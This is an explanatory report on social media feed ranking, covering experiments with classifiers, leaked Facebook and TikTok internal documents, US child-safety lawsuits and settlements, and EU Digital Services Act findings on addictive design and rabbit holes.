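Some classifiers don't measure what their names suggest. Stray and colleagues dropped a "nuance" classifier because it mostly detected long comments, and dropped profanity and flirtation classifiers because they flagged constructive posts. The researchers never systematically tested whether the language model behind *Diverse Approval* could predict what Republicans and Democrats would value, so it might have been repeating stereotypes about both.

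Even an accurate classifier can have a political effect. Penalising moral outrage demotes lies designed to make people angry, but it also demotes an angry account of police brutality by someone who saw it. Rewarding posts that both parties like could disadvantage causes that don't yet have majority support in either party. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but a formula that subtracts points for outrage can't easily distinguish constructive conflict from destructive conflict.

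Researchers often answer the charge of censorship by saying that they only reorder posts. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team avoided removing posts because of this concern. The distinction matters to people willing to scroll, but it means little for everyone else, because moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. Engagement ranking also buries most posts, though, and nobody has to defend that choice in public.

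Piccardi suggests giving users more control over the principles behind their feeds. This would remove the need for one definition that suits everybody, and people could switch off a ranking they considered biased. But it might do less to reduce polarisation, because the people who most enjoy attacks on the other party would be least likely to choose a calmer feed. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences had this weakness.

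Members of the Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, free software that would let Bluesky users choose or create feeds of this kind. Unlike participants in these experiments, those users would not be paid to keep a feed for eight weeks or six months, so the number who kept it would be better evidence about retention.

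## Internal documents and regulators' findings

Companies can test a change on millions of people for months, so they know more about their own feeds than outside researchers do. A whistleblower, lawsuits and regulators have made some of this knowledge public without the companies' agreement. Staff writing for colleagues have less reason to flatter a product than staff writing for the company blog, so internal documents are good evidence of the trade-offs a company saw and how it resolved them. But the people who released the documents chose which ones to include, usually to support a case against the company. Many of the figures also come without the size of the test or a margin of error.

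### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to American regulators and the Wall Street Journal. Many concerned a ranking change that Facebook had announced in January 2018, after a year of declining comments, likes and reshares. The change favoured posts that Facebook expected to produce "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to get more out of it.

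The Journal reported the points that Facebook used to measure these interactions.

| Reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before that adjustment, four long comments were worth more than a hundred likes, whether the commenters were congratulating someone or fighting. Germano and colleagues compared this change with their model, in which a heavier weight on likes and shares favours extreme posts.

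Facebook's researchers concluded that the change had bad effects on politics and news. They wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe also complained to Facebook. According to an internal report from 2019, one Polish party's social media team said the new ranking had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half.

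Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and one team's estimate is weak evidence about politics in general. The estimate is still a useful example of an effect the feed experiments couldn't detect. If ranking changes what politicians write, it affects readers with every kind of feed, as Iyer and Schroeder argued. Facebook told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

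### What Facebook's reshare tests found

By 2019 Facebook staff were testing ways to undo some of the damage, including demoting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone through a person who isn't connected to the original author. Time magazine reported in November 2021 that Facebook's researchers expected this to cut views of misinformation in links by about a quarter and in photos by about half. Like WhatsApp's one-chat limit, the rule depends on how far a post has already spread, so nobody has to judge whether the post is true.

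Another proposal was to change Facebook's ranking score, which gave extra weight to posts that the company predicted long chains of people would reshare. In early tests, removing this extra weight from posts about civic issues and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed removing it more widely, Zuckerberg was reluctant. A colleague wrote in a summary of the meeting that Facebook wouldn't do so if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact".

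That condition was very hard to meet. MSI counted reshares and the comments they attracted, so a change designed to reduce resharing would lower it almost by definition. A fall in MSI didn't necessarily mean that people were spending less time on Facebook or leaving it. The Journal's account gives no figures on time spent or retention, so the episode is better evidence of how Facebook made the decision than of how the change would have affected either one.

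Reporting on a third change did cover its effect on use. In September 2020 Facebook stopped giving any weight to the "angry" emoji, which had once counted as much as five likes. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists then found less misinformation and less graphic violence in people's feeds, and no effect on how active people were. The Post didn't report how long they followed users or how small a loss they could have detected. Staff had argued for years about how much activity Facebook might lose by making this change, but any loss seems to have been too small to notice.

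### TikTok's one-hour limit

In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could bypass by entering a passcode. Kentucky later sued TikTok, and faulty redactions in the state's complaint exposed passages from internal documents. NPR reported in October 2024 that, in TikTok's tests, the limit had reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

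That is a fall of 1.4%. If every teenager had stopped at the limit, the average could not have been above 60 minutes, so most of those who reached it must have carried on. Allcott and colleagues' limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, but their participants had chosen the limits themselves, and most had to wait before getting more time. The complaint doesn't give the size or length of TikTok's tests, though TikTok had little reason to understate the success of its own safety tool.

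According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform, and not by whether the tool reduced use. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok said the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. The project manager's remark could have been about one narrow decision, but the figures are harder to explain that way. If they are misleading, TikTok could publish the full test.

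### A safety measure withheld from 15 million people

TikTok spaces out repeated themes with a diversity constraint it calls "dispersion". This is meant to reduce harm by keeping somebody who watches one video about sadness or dieting from getting a long run of them. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document about a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that he was in a control group of about 10% of users for whom TikTok had not switched dispersion on. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group contained about 15 million Americans and that TikTok was measuring the effect on engagement.

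TikTok's reviewers found that the boy had viewed more than 7,500 videos in the last two weeks of his life. About 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, or about 390 a day. About 10% of the videos broke TikTok's rules against normalising suicide or self-harm, so TikTok should have removed them regardless of which group he was in.

Comparing the control group with everyone else could show the effect of dispersion, which one person's history can't. If TikTok chose the group at random, as companies normally do, it ran a very large randomised test of whether variety reduces harm. With 15 million people in the smaller group, TikTok could have detected tiny differences in how many sad videos people saw, how long they watched, and how many were still using the app a year later, but it hasn't published those results.

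TikTok's test also shows that keeping a control group can be ethically problematic. A control group is easy to defend when nobody knows whether a measure helps and the researchers stop the test once they find out. It is much harder to defend if the test is mainly meant to show whether protecting people reduces engagement. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accused TikTok of this in a letter in August.

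In a related allegation, New York claims in a lawsuit that TikTok gave thousands of people, including children, versions of safety tools that did nothing (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). One such tool, "Algo Refresh", lets users reset their recommendations. TikTok disputes the allegations (Tech Times UK, 2026, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests*). A fake button is a good way to separate the effect of a reset from the effect of believing that one happened. But the people who pressed it were trying to get away from their recommendations, and they hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

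### The American cases

Many of these documents became public because of lawsuits that blame platforms' design for harm to children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube disputed the verdict.

The jury found that negligent design was a substantial factor in harming one person. This is compatible with experiments that find little average effect of social media on well-being, because an app could seriously harm a few people while making little difference to most. The verdict doesn't establish which feature caused the harm or whether removing it would have helped.

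A second trial, brought against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in Oakland on 18 August. It ended after eight days, when Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The settlement meant there would be no verdict and Zuckerberg would not testify (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The trial therefore did not establish whether Meta's design was harmful.

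The terms matter more here than the money. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can adjust
- no access between midnight and 6am
- no push notifications during school hours
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

A teenager can't dismiss the two-hour limit alone, which makes it stricter than TikTok's in the way that seems to matter most. But it allows twice as much time, and a teenager who reaches it can open another company's app.

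The settlement tries to address that problem with a conditional payment. Meta pays at least $12 billion regardless, and about $5 billion more if the states persuade its competitors to make similar commitments. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals. If this works, teenagers will have fewer places to move their scrolling to. It would also protect Meta from losing them to TikTok, which is presumably why Meta agreed.

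About a month later TikTok settled with Alabama, making similar promises, some in identical language. Keller reports that Alabama gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. None of these payments depends on whether teenagers sleep better or scroll less.

### What European law requires

In the United States, plaintiffs have to connect an app's design to harm someone suffered. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes companies do more of that work. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommender systems, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

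A company can therefore break the law by failing to investigate a risk properly, even if nobody proves that a particular user was harmed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties for the largest platforms. It first sends the company preliminary findings, and the company can examine the evidence and reply in writing. The Commission then decides whether there was a breach. If there was, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

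The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026 that concern friction, variety or engagement ranking.

| | TikTok, 6 February | Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | TikTok, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Addictive design | Addictive design | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos |
| Existing tools | Time tools are easy to dismiss | Time tools are easy to dismiss, including those on by default for teenagers | Variety measures don't reduce repetition enough |
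| Scrolling | Disable endless scrolling "over time" | Turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default | No specific demand |
| Breaks | Effective breaks, including at night | Effective breaks | No specific demand |
| Ranking | Adapt the recommender | Make it "less engagement-oriented" | Rely more on stated preferences and stop using viewing time |

### Time tools that are too easy to dismiss

The February findings come close to setting a legal test for friction. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects that TikTok's time tools "introduce limited friction" and don't seem to help people control their use. It also objects that parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. The Commission accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how often people open the app and how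 long minors spend on it at night.

Kentucky's figures closely fit the criticism of the time tools. But the Commission's press release gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large a reduction it would consider effective. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

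Five months later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made nearly the same case against Meta, adding that Meta's tips and links to mental health resources do little to reduce the risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the maximum fine at about $12 billion, based on Meta's 2025 turnover. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, questions the legal basis for announcing such findings and asks what purpose they serve. A press release also gives a company's critics the Commission's conclusions without the evidence they would need to check them.

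Among the demanded changes, switching off autoplay has better experimental support than ending endless scrolling. The Commission's investigators reviewed research and company documents but did not test the changes on users. Even a final decision that TikTok's current tools are inadequate would not show that the replacements work.

"By default" could also mean different things in practice. Many viewers in the Netflix experiment planned to turn autoplay back on. If Instagram asked people on their first visit whether they wanted endless scrolling back, many would presumably press "yes" to dismiss the question.

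### Rabbit holes and dispersion

The November case is about repetition. The Commission's officials deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. A few of these are harmless, but officials argued that hundreds or thousands in a row can damage someone's mental health (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They said the case was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends.

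TikTok had recognised the problem in its 2025 risk report, under the name "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok arrived at the report's ratings. TikTok rated the risk from a broad category of "online engagement" harms as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them. It based the lower rating partly on its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals only with videos that TikTok allows, so these removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

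Without that figure, "dispersion" could describe very different limits. If TikTok had kept sad videos from appearing twice in a row in the boy's feed, up to 3,750 of the 7,500 videos could still have been sad, or about 270 a day. A limit of one in five would have allowed about 107 a day. Either rule would make the feed look more varied, but someone who watches for many hours would still see a great deal of distressing material.

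The Commission says that TikTok's measures "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Officials added that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible for a regulator but prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

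Independent research supports one of these claims. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, tested how TikTok's feed responds when an account tries to avoid a topic. Marking videos "not interested" worked better than any other explicit signal, although TikTok buries the button in its menus. Once the accounts stopped rejecting videos, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Users who want to avoid a topic therefore have to keep rejecting its videos, a kind of friction that discourages the wrong action.

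TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" in remarks quoted by Bot Mutiny, and said they misrepresented how the platform works. The company also said it gives people direct control over what they see.

### Would dropping viewing time help?

According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's examples of possible changes include switching off viewing time as a signal, relying more on what users say they want, making the controls easier to find, and testing the algorithm regularly. Switching off viewing time would be a large change for TikTok because many people swipe from video to video without liking anything, so how long they watch may be most of what TikTok knows about their tastes. The argument for doing so is that people stare at things that upset them, and the ranking treats this as interest.

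YouTube's retention rose after it added watch time to its ranking, which is a reason for some caution about dropping viewing time from TikTok's. Watch time can expose clickbait, because people click on a misleading title and then leave. If TikTok dropped viewing time but kept likes and comments, it would still rank videos by engagement and might favor those that prompt a quick tap.

Ranking by stated preferences could also harm some users. Milli and colleagues found that it produced a calmer feed of political posts, but their participants were adults judging ordinary tweets. A teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos, and a firm limit on repetition could help them more than a better way of expressing preferences.

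### No final decision yet

As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no final decision, fine or binding commitment in any of these three cases. The Berlin digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie reports in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the November findings were the fifth preliminary set against TikTok. The group complains that TikTok has faced no far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could already step in.

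TikTok has made binding commitments in other cases. In August 2024 it agreed to keep TikTok Lite Rewards, a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, out of the EU permanently. In December 2025 it settled a dispute about the transparency of its advertising. Giving up the rewards scheme was much easier than rebuilding the main feed would be. The Commission's case against X gives some idea of how long a contested decision is likely to take. The Commission took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a €120 million fine, and the issues in that case, such as paid verification badges, were far simpler than the effects of a recommender system.

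In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), Dittmer, who researches platforms for Amnesty International, blames the law for part of the delay. Companies write their own risk reports, and regulators then have to prove them inadequate without having set clear standards beforehand. She wants binding design rules and a requirement that companies use specific evidence to prove their products are safe.

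Two new laws may supply some of those rules. Isola expects the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act to require controls for turning off features like autoplay and endless scrolling. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Its effect will depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted, because a platform could add one survey question to its formula with a tiny weight and leave the feed almost unchanged.
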